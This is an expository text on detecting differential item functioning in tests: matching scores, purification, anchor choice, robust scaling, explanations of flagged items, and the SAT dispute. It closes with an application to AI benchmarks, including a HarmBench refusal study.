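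Leaving the studied item out of the matching score can make this problem worse, even though it stops the item from affecting the score used to test it. In the first section's example, high-ability people get the item without DIF right with probability 0.8, and low-ability people with probability 0.4. If we match people on their answer to a second item exactly like it, then among those who got the second item right, 82% of the reference group and 46% of the focal group have high ability. Their success rates on the studied item are 73% and 58%, so matching has barely reduced the raw gap of 16 points.

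Matching on the total for both items removes the false DIF. Everyone who scored 0 got the studied item wrong and everyone who scored 2 got it right, so the groups don't differ at those scores. People who scored 1 got one item right, and because the items are alike, it was the studied item half the time in both groups.

The same thing happens under the Rasch model, even when the items differ in difficulty. For a person of ability θ, the odds of getting item 1 right and item 2 wrong, instead of the reverse, are

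exp(θ − b₁)/exp(θ − b₂) = exp(b₂ − b₁),

where b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties. Ability cancels, so among people with a total of 1, it no longer matters which group is more able. Holland and Thayer proved that including the studied item in the Mantel-Haenszel matching score compensates completely for a difference in ability when the Rasch model holds and the other items are free of DIF.

If items differ in discrimination, ability no longer cancels. Suppose the second item is the easier one from the first section, with success rates of 0.95 and 0.85. It separates the ability levels less sharply in log-odds than the studied item does. Among people with a total of 1, 14% of the reference group and 12% of the focal group got the studied item right. The studied item therefore appears slightly biased against the focal group, and the second item appears slightly biased in the focal group's favour.

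SIBTEST matches on a separate subtest, so it needs an explicit correction. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, built one from the regression of true on observed scores. At each subtest score k, the analyst

1. uses Kelley's formula to estimate the expected true score in each group, V_R(k) and V_F(k);
2. finds the midpoint, V(k), of these two values;
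3. estimates how steeply each group's success on the studied item rises with true score, using the results at the neighbouring scores k − 1 and k + 1;
4. moves each group's success rate along that slope to the midpoint.

If Y_g(k) is the group's average result on the studied item and M_g(k) is the slope, the adjusted average is

Y*_g(k) = Y_g(k) + M_g(k)[V(k) − V_g(k)].

In the example, people who scored 60 have an expected true score of 60 in the reference group and 58 in the focal group, with a midpoint of 59. Suppose that success on the studied item rises by 2 percentage points for each point of true score, and that 62% of these people in the reference group and 58% in the focal group got the item right. Adjusting both rates to a true score of 59 lowers the reference group's rate by 2 percentage points and raises the focal group's by 2. Both adjusted rates are 60%, so the whole gap came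 from the difference in ability.

The correction uses straight-line approximations for the relation between true and observed scores and for the studied item's curve between the two groups' true scores. Guessing and large differences in ability make both approximations less accurate. Shealy and Stout tested the correction on simulated tests of 25 or 40 items that had no bias, with group means one standard deviation apart. Testing one item at the 5% level, SIBTEST gave false alarms in 1% to 10% of trials, depending on the condition, and Mantel-Haenszel in 2% to 15%. With only 100 trials per condition, some of this spread is due to chance, but chance alone does not explain a rate of 15%. When SIBTEST examined three items together, its false-alarm rate reached 16% in one condition.

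### Biased items in the matching score

A biased item distorts the matching score, which makes other items look biased in the opposite direction. Suppose five items follow the Rasch model. At equal ability, items 1, 2 and 3 are equally hard for both groups, while items 4 and 5 are easier for the focal group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. Focal-group members therefore tend to score higher on items 4 and 5 than reference-group members of the same ability. A focal-group member with the same total as a reference-group member is thus, on average, somewhat less able and tends to do worse on items 1 to 3.

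An item's apparent DIF is approximately its own DIF minus the average DIF of the other items in the matching score. Item 1 has no DIF, and the other four items average (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35, so item 1 appears harder for the focal group by 0.35, a delta of about −0.8.

Purification tries to undo this by removing flagged items from the matching score and repeating the analysis. The analyst

1. tests every item using the full score;
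2. builds a new matching score without the flagged items;
3. tests every item again, including the flagged ones, adding the studied item back to the score while testing it;
4. repeats the last two steps until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

The table shows the apparent deltas for the five items, if the analyst flags any delta beyond 1 in either direction.

| Items in the matching score | Items 1–3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Flagged |
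|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +1.5 | 5 |
| 1–4 | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.5 | 4 and 5 |
| 1–3 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.9 | 4 and 5 |

The first round misses item 4 because item 5 partly hides it. By the third round the deltas are correct.

But suppose that items 3, 4 and 5 are each easier for the focal group by 0.8, and only items 1 and 2 are fair. In the first round, the fair items have apparent deltas of −1.4 and the biased ones have apparent deltas of +0.9, so the analyst removes the two fair items. In the second round, the matching score contains only items that are biased by the same amount, so they appear to have no DIF, while the fair items have apparent deltas of −1.9. The procedure then stops, with the biased items kept and the fair ones removed. This is why Wallin and Huang warn that convergence alone does not establish that the remaining items are free of DIF.

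Purification works well when biased items are a clear minority. Lee (2025), in *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, generated 3,200 test forms on which 20% of the items were harder for the focal group. The groups had equal average ability, so Kelley's formula did not affect the results. Lee set the forms to measure ability with low, medium or high precision. Without purification, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 4.9% of the fair items on the least precise forms and 13.8% on the most precise. One round of purification cut the rate on the most precise forms to 4.6% and raised the share of biased items detected on them from 87% to 91%.

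A more precise test reduces the chance error in the matching score but does not remove the bias. The bias becomes easier to detect, including where it wrongly appears in unbiased items. On forms with no biased items, the false-flag rate was about 4% at every level of precision.

The results can be unstable on real tests. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, analysed six items taken by 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, some with a vocational education and some straight from secondary school. When they removed two flagged items and repeated the analysis, one item that had looked fair showed DIF, and two that had shown DIF no longer did.

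### Bias that every item shares

Suppose every item on a test is harder for the focal group by 0.5 in log-odds. This might happen if all the questions used difficult English and many focal-group members were still learning the language. No analysis of the answers alone could detect this added difficulty.

Write the log-odds that a focal-group member gets item j right as

θ − b_j + δ_j,

where b_j is the item's difficulty for the reference group and δ_j is its DIF. Now add any constant c to the ability of everyone in the focal group, and subtract c from every δ_j. The log-odds do not change for any person on any item. A test with δ_j = −0.5 on every item therefore gives the same data as a fair test taken by a focal group whose ability is 0.5 lower.

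The data determine how the items compare with one another, because the difference δ_j − δ_k stays the same when the analyst adds the same constant to every δ. An analyst can therefore learn that item 4 favours the focal group more than item 1 does, but not whether item 4 favours the focal group, item 1 disfavours it, or both.

*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example in which pupils at the end of primary school and pupils at the start of secondary school take the same three arithmetic items. Item 1 is 365 − 277, item 2 is (4 + 2 × 3) − 7, and item 3 involves adding fractions. Relative to item 1, items 2 and 3 are each 1.5 log-odds easier for the secondary pupils than for the primary pupils. The table shows two ways of putting the difficulties on a common scale.

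| | Primary pupils | Secondary pupils, anchored on item 1 | Secondary pupils, anchored on items 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Item 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

With item 1 as the anchor, items 2 and 3 have DIF in favour of the secondary pupils. With items 2 and 3 as anchors, only item 1 has DIF, and it is against the secondary pupils. The second choice also raises their estimated abilities by 1.5. Both choices fit the data equally well, but if the school sets a passing level on the primary pupils' scale, about 10% of the secondary pupils pass under the first choice and half under the second.

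You might prefer the second version because it treats fewer items as having DIF. Bechger and Maris reply that the belief that DIF items are a minority is an opinion, which no data can confirm or refute. It would also mean, oddly, that the same item could have DIF on a test where items like it are rare but not on one where they are common. They conclude that it is a mistake to treat DIF as a property of a single item, and that analysts should test pairs of items instead.

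Their test estimates item difficulties separately in each group. For each pair of items, it takes the difference in difficulty in one group, subtracts the same difference in the other group, and divides the result by its standard error. The result doesn't depend on the choice of anchor. Bechger and colleagues applied this to 15 items from an IQ test, which 424 twelve-year-olds took on a computer and 572 took on paper. About 22% of the pairs differed significantly between the groups. The items seemed to form clusters of seven, five and three, and within each cluster the relative difficulties were roughly the same in both groups. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which cluster, if any, is fair.

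The argument is right about what the answers can establish, but it doesn't show that item-level DIF is meaningless. DIF is defined by comparing people who are equal on the construct, and test developers usually know something about the construct from sources other than the answers. In the arithmetic example, the content experts prefer item 1 as the anchor because children in both schools should find subtraction easy, while item 2 requires rules about the order of operations that some primary pupils find confusing. Their reason comes from knowledge of the curriculum, and someone could dispute it.

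An outside criterion, such as the college grades in Cleary's study, can also help. If a test understates the ability of everyone in the focal group, they should later earn higher grades than their scores predict, unless the grades are biased in the same way.

### Choosing anchors

Most analysts still want to know which items to review, so they need an assumption that fixes the common scale. The simplest is that certain items, named in advance as anchors, have no DIF. Choosing the wrong anchor can badly distort the estimates, as Wallin and Huang show with the DIF values used above for purification, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst anchors on item 5, its DIF is set to zero, so the five values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the focal group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The three fair items now appear strongly biased against the focal group.

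A longer anchor links the two groups' scales more precisely if all its items are fair, but each added item is another chance to include a biased one. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) shows how much the choice of anchor can matter on a 13-item exam that two groups of students sat in back-to-back sessions. When the first item was the anchor, almost every item except the ninth appeared to differ between the groups. With a different anchoring, only three items differed substantially, including the first. A selection rule based on the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the items' differences are, chose item 12 as the anchor.

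Methods that choose anchors from the data have to assume something about the pattern of DIF. One approach chooses the constant c that minimizes the total absolute DIF, Σ|δ_j − c|. Under the Rasch model, this c is the median of the δ_j. For 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 the median is 0, which is correct. For 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 it is 0.8, which makes the three biased items look fair, the same error that purification produced. Requiring the DIF values to add up to zero sets c to the mean instead, which is wrong whenever the true values don't add up to zero.

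Analysts sometimes compare several methods. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of AI models, checks anchors chosen with Lord's chi-square against Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression because of concerns about circularity. If the methods agree, the choice of anchors is less likely to depend on a particular response model. But both checks match on the total score for the same items, so they could share a bias that affects the whole test.

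### Robust scaling

Robust scaling lets all the items contribute to the common scale, but gives less weight to those that disagree with the rest. Halpin (2026), in *robustDIF*, describes a software package for the method. The analyst first fits item curves separately in each group, writing the log-odds of success on item i in group g as a_igθ + d_ig. If item i has no DIF, the difference between its intercepts, d_i2 − d_i1, comes from the difference in the groups' average ability. Dividing by the item's slope gives an estimate of that difference in standard deviations:

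(d_i2 − d_i1)/a_i1.

Each item gives an estimate of this kind. Without DIF, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error, so an item with DIF should stand out. The usual method takes the plain average of the estimates. The robust method starts with a provisional value, reduces the weight of items whose estimates are far from it, calculates a new weighted average, and repeats until the value stops changing. An item whose estimate is far enough away gets no weight. The analyst sets the cut-off by choosing an acceptable rate of false flags, and tests each item's distance from the final value.

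In Halpin's simulated example, the comparison group's average ability is 0.5 standard deviations higher, and the first of five items has DIF of 0.5 standard deviations. Using a version of the formula that averages the two groups' slopes, the method estimates the ability difference as 0.38, with a standard error of 0.09. The estimate from item 1 is 0.35 above this, far more than chance would explain, so the item gets zero weight. The estimate from item 5 is 0.36 below, but it is much less precise, so the method does not flag the item.

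The package also tests whether DIF changes the estimated difference between the groups. This check is useful when the purpose is to compare the groups rather than revise the test, because an item can have clear DIF and still barely affect the comparison. Here the plain average is also 0.38 because the deviations of items 1 and 5 happen to cancel, which they might not do in another sample.

Robust scaling avoids the all-or-nothing decisions of purification, but it still requires the fair items to agree with one another more than the biased ones do. If most items share the same bias, the method treats the fair ones as outliers. Halpin recommends plotting the function that the method minimises to check that it has a single clear minimum. A second minimum would show that another group of items supports a different scale, although the plot would not show which group is fair.

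### A second skill

So far δ_j has been just a number attached to an item. Shealy and Stout explain where it might come from. Suppose an item measures the ability the test is meant to measure, θ, but also requires a second skill, η, such as reading comprehension on a mathematics test. Let P(θ, η) be the chance of a correct answer for someone with both abilities. An analyst who matches people on θ alone sees an average over the second skill:

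T_g(θ) = ∫ P(θ, η) f_g(η | θ) dη,

where f_g(η | θ) is the distribution of the second skill among people in group g whose main ability is θ. The function P is the same for everyone, so two people with the same θ and η have the same chance of success whatever their group. The item has DIF if T_R(θ) and T_F(θ) differ. For that to happen, the item has to draw on η, and the groups have to differ in η among people with the same θ.

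A difference in average η between the whole groups is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose θ and η are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and their correlation, r, is the same in both. Within group g, the average η of people with ability θ is μ_ηg + r(θ − μ_θg). Subtracting the focal group's average from the reference group's gives

(μ_ηR − μ_ηF) − r(μ_θR − μ_θF),

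which Shealy and Stout call the potential for bias. Suppose the reference group is one standard deviation higher in mathematics, and r is 0.5. If it is also half a standard deviation higher in reading, the potential is zero and even a wordy item will have no DIF. If the groups are equal in reading, the potential is −0.5, and a wordy item will favour the focal group. Among people equally good at mathematics, focal-group members are then the better readers.

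Fairly small differences can matter. In Shealy and Stout's simulations, a potential of 0.3 on an item that drew heavily on the second skill lowered the focal group's chance of success by 4 or 5 percentage points. Even when the potential was 0.2 and three items each drew on that skill half as much, SIBTEST detected their combined DIF in 53% to 96% of trials, depending on the condition.

SIBTEST can do this only if the matching subtest measures θ alone. Shealy and Stout admit that deciding which items measure only θ is extremely difficult, and leave it to expert opinion or evidence from outside the test. If every item is wordy, with log-odds of success of, for example, θ + 0.6η − b_j, the whole test measures the mixture θ + 0.6η. People matched on that mixture have the same chance of success as each other on any given item, so there is no DIF, even though poor readers lose marks throughout.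 If a few plain calculations were added to such a test, they could look like the biased items.

Bechger and colleagues explain their clusters similarly. Items in different clusters measure different abilities, and DIF appears because the relation between these abilities differs between the groups. On this account, looking for the one correct anchor partly means choosing which ability the test should measure.

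One remedy is to measure the second skill and match on both. If the DIF disappears, the second skill probably explains it, but whether the item is fair still depends on whether that skill is part of the construct the test is meant to measure. Wallin and Huang note that DIF can appear because the matching variable leaves out part of that construct. In that case, matching on both skills corrects a mistake in the analysis. If the second skill, such as reading, is not part of the construct, matching on it removes the statistical signal, but the item still disadvantages the focal group just as much.

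Often nobody has measured the second skill, but computer-based tests can provide indirect evidence of it because they record how people work. Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, use logs from an international survey of adult skills in which people sorted emails, filled in spreadsheets and used simulated websites. They report that adding information from such logs to a DIF analysis can identify and reduce group differences that come from outside the construct. It is hard to decide which behaviour to adjust for. Someone may take many steps because they are unfamiliar with the software or because they don't know how to solve the problem, and adjusting for steps taken for the second reason would remove part of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

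## From a flagged item to the cause of the difference

After an item is flagged, the developer still has to find the cause. The usual next step is expert review. Specialists in the subject look for something in the item that could have helped or hindered one group, such as an unfamiliar setting or a poor translation. Developers can also run cognitive interviews, in which people explain their thinking as they answer.

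If the reviewers find a likely cause, they have to decide whether it belongs to the construct. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the usual rule that developers can reasonably keep an item if the second skill is part of what the test should measure, but should reword or remove the item if the skill is not.

Each option has a drawback. A reworded item is in effect a new one, so the developer has to try it out again. Removing an item may leave part of the subject uncovered. The developer can also keep the item but give each group its own response curve. Wallin and Huang note that this preserves the item's information about people within a group but changes how it contributes to comparisons between groups. Two people with identical answers could then receive different ability estimates because they belong to different groups, which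 would be hard to defend in an admission test.

Sometimes DIF comes from the statistical model rather than from anything in the item. The usual response curve is symmetric, and fitting it to an item whose true curve is asymmetric can create DIF. Wallin and Huang describe work on an international mathematics and science test in which some of the DIF between countries disappeared when the researchers allowed asymmetric curves.

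### How well reviewers explain flagged items

Reviewers have a poor record of explaining DIF. *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias* describes a review of eight flagged questions from a British postgraduate medical examination. The ten reviewers were clinicians and included men and women, white and non-white people, and people trained in the UK and abroad. They knew that each question had DIF, but not which group it favoured or by how much. None could convincingly explain the DIF in any of the eight questions.

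Reviewers do somewhat better when they know which items were flagged, but their explanations are then harder to trust. In *Grade-Related Differential Item Functioning in General English Proficiency Test-Kids Listening*, two teachers looked for items that might favour children in Grade 5 or Grade 6. They found none before they knew which items had DIF. Once they knew, they explained four of the flagged items by pointing out that schools don't teach "be going to" until the second term of Grade 5. They couldn't explain the others, including one that asked whether a picture showed a pair of socks.

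These studies are small, but their results are consistent with *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, a review of practice which reports that educational studies have typically found low agreement between expert reviews and statistical results. The paper still recommends expert review, especially for translated questionnaires, where DIF may come from the translation or from a real difference in how people in two cultures respond.

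Some attempts have apparently succeeded. In *Using Interpretable Machine Learning for Differential Item Functioning Detection in Psychometric Tests*, Kraus, Wild and Hilbert (2024) trained a model to predict whether children had a migration background from their ability scores and their answers to a reading test. If shuffling the answers to one item makes the predictions much worse, that item carries information about group membership beyond what the ability scores provide. One item stood out on all their criteria, and its content suggested plausible reasons for the difference.

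However, someone who already knows that an item has DIF can often think of a plausible reason for it. Using the explanation to make a prediction is a better test than judging whether it is plausible. If "be going to" caused the DIF in the listening test, new items with that phrase should also favour Grade 6, and the advantage should shrink when the item writers replace the phrase.

### Predicting DIF from the wording

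Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, looked for patterns across 42,180 test items, far more than any panel could review. The items were written for state tests of English and mathematics in grades 3 to 11, and the results came from students in 20 US states and territories. The item writers had followed fairness guidelines, so obvious bias should have been rare. Only 2.7% of the items favoured male students, and 3.3% favoured female students, by at least 1 on the delta scale (or its equivalent for items with partial credit).

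Maeda and Lu took a language model already trained on general text and fine-tuned it to estimate, from an item's text, the probability that the item favoured the focal group, the reference group or neither. The training targets allowed for uncertainty in the DIF estimates. For example, the target for an item with a delta of −1.2 and a standard error of 0.3 was a 75% chance of DIF against the focal group and a 25% chance of no DIF beyond the threshold. They used about 80% of the items for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 10% to test the model.

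The table gives R², the share of the variation in DIF across the test items that the model's predictions accounted for. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of the total variation in DIF that was sampling error, calculated by squaring the average standard error and dividing by the variance of the DIF values.

| Focal and reference groups | R² | Variation due to sampling error |
|---|---|---|
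| Female and male | .32 | 27% |
| Asian and white | .20 | 41% |
| Hispanic and white | .16 | 40% |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | .12 | 48% |
| Black and white | .11 | 61% |
| Students with and without disabilities | .11 | 51% |
| English learners and other students | .08 | 17% |
| Native American and white | .04 | All of it |

No model could have done well on the Native American comparison, because it had an average of only 166 focal-group students per item. For gender, a perfect model could have reached an R² of about .73, so wording accounted for a little under half of what was predictable. The result for English learners is more surprising, because most of the variation in their DIF was real but the model predicted little of it. One possible reason is that Maeda and Lu had to leave out images, audio, and reading and listening passages. The missing passages affected 37% of the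 items.

Maeda and Lu then used SHAP, an explanation method that gives each word an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to a particular prediction. The attributions were fairly unstable. When they trained the gender model twice with different random starting points, the two sets of attributions had a correlation of only .60, so they averaged them. They also replaced the most influential word, or part of a word, in each item with a marker for an unknown word. The correlation between the attribution and the resulting change in the prediction was .95 for words favouring female students and .71 for words favouring male students. This is good evidence about what the model relied on, but it doesn't show that changing those words would change how students answer.

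Many of the influential words named parts of the subject. "Summarize", "narrator" and "inference" favoured female students, while "rounded", "growth" and "nearest" favoured male students. "Quotient" and "decimal" favoured Black students over white students with similar scores. Maeda and Lu concluded that many of these words marked narrower topics that the test is meant to cover.

Suppose an English test has 32 reading items and 8 writing items. Girls and boys who read equally well do equally well on the reading items, but the girls do better on each writing item by 1.5 on the delta scale. If the analyst matches on the total score, the writing items have apparent deltas of about +1.2 and the reading items about −0.3. Only the writing items reach category B, because they are in the minority. Reviewers would find no flaw in their wording, since these items differ from the rest only in testing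 writing. I find this a convincing explanation for many failed reviews, although lists of words can't confirm it. A direct test would be to match students on a separate writing score and check whether the DIF disappears.

Other words are harder to explain as part of the subject. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour white students. In one item, "dog walks" favoured students without disabilities, and Maeda and Lu suggest that some students with disabilities may have difficulty walking a dog. But the lists also include words such as "a" and "is", which look like noise.

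Maeda and Lu warn that the attributions are correlational. If "read the following story" has a high attribution, deleting the phrase may not change the item's DIF, because the cause may be that one group is better at reading stories. Item writers could use the model to choose which drafts to check, but should not delete words just because they have high attributions. The model may also miss blatant bias, since it was trained on items that had already been through careful quality control.

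*Predicting Differential Item Functioning with Machine Learning*, a conference paper from April 2026, considers an item's format as well as its language. It uses mathematics and reading results from PISA 2022, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for about 4,000 students each from the United States, Germany and Canada. Logistic regression first identifies the items with DIF. Machine-learning models then predict which items have DIF from features of the items and the students, including the students' access to technology. The preliminary results suggest that interactive items and items with complex language disadvantage students with limited access to technology. This gives developers something specific to change, but the effective sample is smaller than the number of students, because the number of items matters more for learning which kinds of item have DIF.

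### Finding the second skill in response records

In *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025) looked for causes of DIF in response records from the international survey of adult skills. They analysed the actions that 8,398 adults in 17 countries took on 13 computer tasks. They treated people over about 47 as the focal group and found DIF by age on nearly all the tasks.

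They assumed that the DIF came from an unmeasured second skill and used the records to build a stand-in for it. The method

1. turns each person's sequence of clicks, drags and keystrokes into 100 numerical features;
2. combines the features into a single weighted score;
3. chooses the weights so that, once the model includes ability and this score, adding age group improves its predictions as little as possible;
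4. compares the action records of people with very high and very low scores, to see what the score represents.

In one task, people had to sort replies to a party invitation into email folders. After adjustment for ability, the score correlated at 0.61 with whether people dragged and dropped the emails. Of those who did, 74.4% got the task right, compared with 26.3% of those who did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that older people may be less used to dragging and dropping, or may make more mistakes when the text is small and the folders are close together.

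This is a useful lead, but the method selects the score to make the age difference disappear, so its disappearance is not independent evidence of the cause. Wallin and Huang note more generally that a group difference may shrink after the analyst adjusts for a behaviour, even if that behaviour did not cause the DIF. An experiment could settle this by giving some people a version of the task with larger text or a simple "move to folder" button.

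Adjusting for the behaviour can also remove most of what the task measures. Fisher information measures how precisely an item distinguishes between people of different ability. After the age adjustment in the logistic model, it fell from 0.83 to 0.20 for the email task and from 0.51 to 0.01 for a task about buying a book, which left the book task almost useless as a measure of ability.

The survey defines its construct as using digital technology to find information, communicate and carry out practical tasks. Dragging an email into a folder could reasonably count as part of that. Difficulty reading small text is easier to call irrelevant, so Chen and colleagues' two explanations would lead to different decisions about the item.

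### The dispute over easy SAT questions

Freedle (2003), in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, claimed that DIF on the verbal part of the SAT was related to item difficulty. Among students with the same total score, white students tended to do better on easy items and Black students on hard ones. A possible reason, described in The American Prospect, is that easy questions use everyday words, which may have different meanings in different communities, while hard questions use words that students are more likely to have studied.

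The argument does not require any single item to be very unfair, because many small differences in the same direction could add up. The test maker also decides how many easy and hard questions to include. Freedle proposed giving colleges a second score for minority students, based on the harder half of the test. He expected this to raise some students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points and to reduce the average gap between white and minority students by a third.

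*Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias* (Dorans, 2010) gives the reply from ETS, whose own researchers had documented a correlation between DIF and difficulty in 1989. Dorans did not dispute the correlation, but objected mainly that Freedle had greatly overstated the effect by dividing correct answers by the number of people who attempted each question, leaving out those who skipped it.

Suppose that in each of two matched groups, 80% of people get an early question right and 40% get a late one right. Everyone in the first group answers both questions, but half of the second group never answers the late one. Freedle's calculation leaves out people who didn't answer, so the second group's success rate on the late question is 80% (40 of every 50 who tried it). Its average over the two questions is then 80%, against 60% for the first group, although the two groups did equally well. When Dorans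 included the people who hadn't answered, the differences on the hard half of the test became much smaller.

Dorans also objected to the proposed score because, for Black test takers, the hard half was less reliable (.83) than the easy half (.89). Dorans compared using the score to setting a high-jump bar at eight feet for a whole high school. No one would clear it, so the difference between the school's high jumpers and everyone else would disappear, along with any information about how high they can jump. The Golden Rule settlement's preference for items with small gaps had the same weakness.

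Other critics attributed the pattern to guessing. If the measurement error discussed earlier leaves matched Black students with slightly lower true scores on average, they will do slightly worse on items that separate ability levels well. Guessing makes hard items less dependent on ability, so hard items can appear to favour Black students even if no item is biased.

*Unfair Treatment* (Santelices and Wilson, 2010) repeated Freedle's analysis on SAT editions from 1994 and 1999, by which time ETS had begun screening items for DIF. Santelices and Wilson changed the calculations to address some of the criticisms and still found the pattern for Black and white students on the verbal test. Inside Higher Ed reports that they did not find it for Latino students. Their result suggests that neither Freedle's old data nor his choice of DIF index fully explains the pattern.

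Dorans replied that their samples were too small to measure the correlation between DIF and difficulty reliably. For the same 1999 items, the correlation was −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in another. Difficulty here is the share of people who answer correctly, so a negative correlation means that easier items are less favourable to Black students. With data on 28,753 Black and 227,931 white students, the correlation was −0.18. For the 1994 edition, it was −0.02.

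The full data also allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. Across items on the 1999 edition, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the standardization index and 0.20 for the share of Black students answering correctly. With a correlation of −0.18, the expected difference in DIF between an item that 70% of Black students answer correctly and one that 30% do is 0.18 × (0.03/0.20) × 0.40, or about one percentage point, which is small, as Dorans said.

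The evidence did not support Freedle's remedy either. Santelices and Wilson (2015), in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, tested the hard-half score on graduates of California public schools, including some who went on to the University of California. The hard-half score was not significantly better than the ordinary SAT score at improving minority students' chances of admission or predicting college results, and it did not significantly reduce the overprediction of minority students' grades.

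### Differences over a whole test

Dorans found that the standardization index averaged 0.00 across the 78 items of the 1999 edition. This might seem to show that the test as a whole was fair, but matching on the total score makes such a result almost inevitable. Suppose the score is the number of correct answers. People who score k have k correct answers whichever group they belong to, so

Σⱼ Pⱼ(correct | k, focal) = Σⱼ Pⱼ(correct | k, reference) = k,

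where the sum runs over all the items, j. Any advantage that one group has on some items must therefore be balanced by disadvantages on others. The SAT deducted points for wrong answers, so the balance there was not exact.

To find out whether a whole test favours one group, the analyst has to compare people of equal ability, with the scale fixed by trustworthy anchor items or outside evidence. Differential test functioning is the difference between the groups' expected total scores at the same ability:

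D(θ) = Σⱼ [Pⱼ(correct | θ, focal) − Pⱼ(correct | θ, reference)].

If two items each lower the focal group's chance of success by 10 percentage points and two others raise it by 10, the expected total is unchanged, which is called DIF cancellation. A developer who removed only the two items that disadvantage the focal group would leave a test that favours that group by 0.2 points. If all four items disadvantaged the focal group, removing them would correct a difference of 0.4 points.

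Even when it does not cancel out, DIF on a few items can be small compared with the total gap between groups. On the 1999 SAT edition, white students answered 62% of the verbal items correctly on average and Black students 49%, a gap of about 10 questions out of 78. The largest DIF on any item was 9 percentage points, or 0.09 of a question.

*Differential item functioning analysis on the Geriatric Depression Scale-15* compares group averages with and without the flagged items. On the full questionnaire, people with a chronic illness averaged 5.60 and people without one averaged 4.24, a gap of 1.36 points. Without the flagged items, the averages were 4.62 and 3.54, a gap of 1.08 points. The spread of scores was also smaller on the shorter scale, so the gap measured in standard deviations hardly changed, from about 0.34 to 0.32. The gap between villagers and city residents rose slightly, from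 about 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations.

Differences can also cancel across ability levels, as they did for the crossing curves. Suppose half the people have low ability and half have high ability, and a two-item test has the following differences in expected score (focal group minus reference group).

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| High ability | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

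*Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* uses measures that treat this cancellation differently. The signed test difference lets differences cancel across both items and people, and is zero here. The unsigned test difference allows no cancellation and is 0.3. A third measure adds up the item differences for each person, then averages the absolute values of those sums. It gives 0.1, which is how far DIF shifts a typical person's expected score. If a college admits only high scorers, the +0.1 in the bottom row matters most.

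Individual items may still be unacceptable even when their differences cancel in the total score. Wallin and Huang point out that differences in particular content areas can still matter. If a test's algebra items favour one group and its geometry items favour the other, the total may be fair to both, but a teacher who uses the separate algebra and geometry results to decide who needs extra help could misjudge students in each group.

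## DIF when the test-takers are AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to test and score AI models. DIF analysis applies to benchmarks almost unchanged, with models as the test-takers and questions as the items. The groups can be model families, developers, or the languages of a translated benchmark.

This kind of analysis examines whether a benchmark is fair to the models that take it. A flagged question might give Llama models an undeserved advantage over Qwen models, but it isn't evidence of whether either would treat people, such as loan applicants, fairly. The analysis still matters because people use benchmark scores to decide which models to buy, release or trust.

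Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* lists DIF among the main threats to conclusions drawn from AI benchmarks. It also notes that many language models prefer certain answer positions, such as option A. If one model family prefers A more strongly than another, questions whose correct answer is A will favour it for a reason unrelated to knowledge. To check for this, an analyst needs each model's result on every question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation depends on such data.

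### One kind of refusal or several

HarmBench is a set of 400 prompts that ask for something harmful, and a model passes an item by refusing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether the HarmBench score measures a single tendency to refuse. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard on which two language models judge every response, and counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks. Of the 398 items they could use, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

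The researchers tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They first matched the models on a single refusal ability estimated from all the items, then repeated the analysis with a separate ability for each kind of request, and again with one for each of seven subject areas. To set the threshold for flagging an item, they simulated 5,000 data sets without DIF and recorded the largest group difference on any item in each. They flagged a real item only if its difference exceeded 95% of those maximums.

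| Models matched on | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for three kinds of request | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven subject areas | 2 | 5 |

The models' responses were the same in all three rows. Only the matching changed, and most of the flags disappeared.

You would expect this if the total score combines different abilities, as it does in the English test with reading and writing items described earlier. If one developer's models are better only at refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, matching models on the total score makes the copyright items seem to favour that developer and the remaining items seem to favour the other developer.

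There is separate evidence that HarmBench does combine several abilities. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and tested how well different models of ability predicted them. The prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258 for a three-ability model and 0.322 for the best single-ability model. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright correlated at only 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. They suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, which has little to do with recognising a request as harmful.

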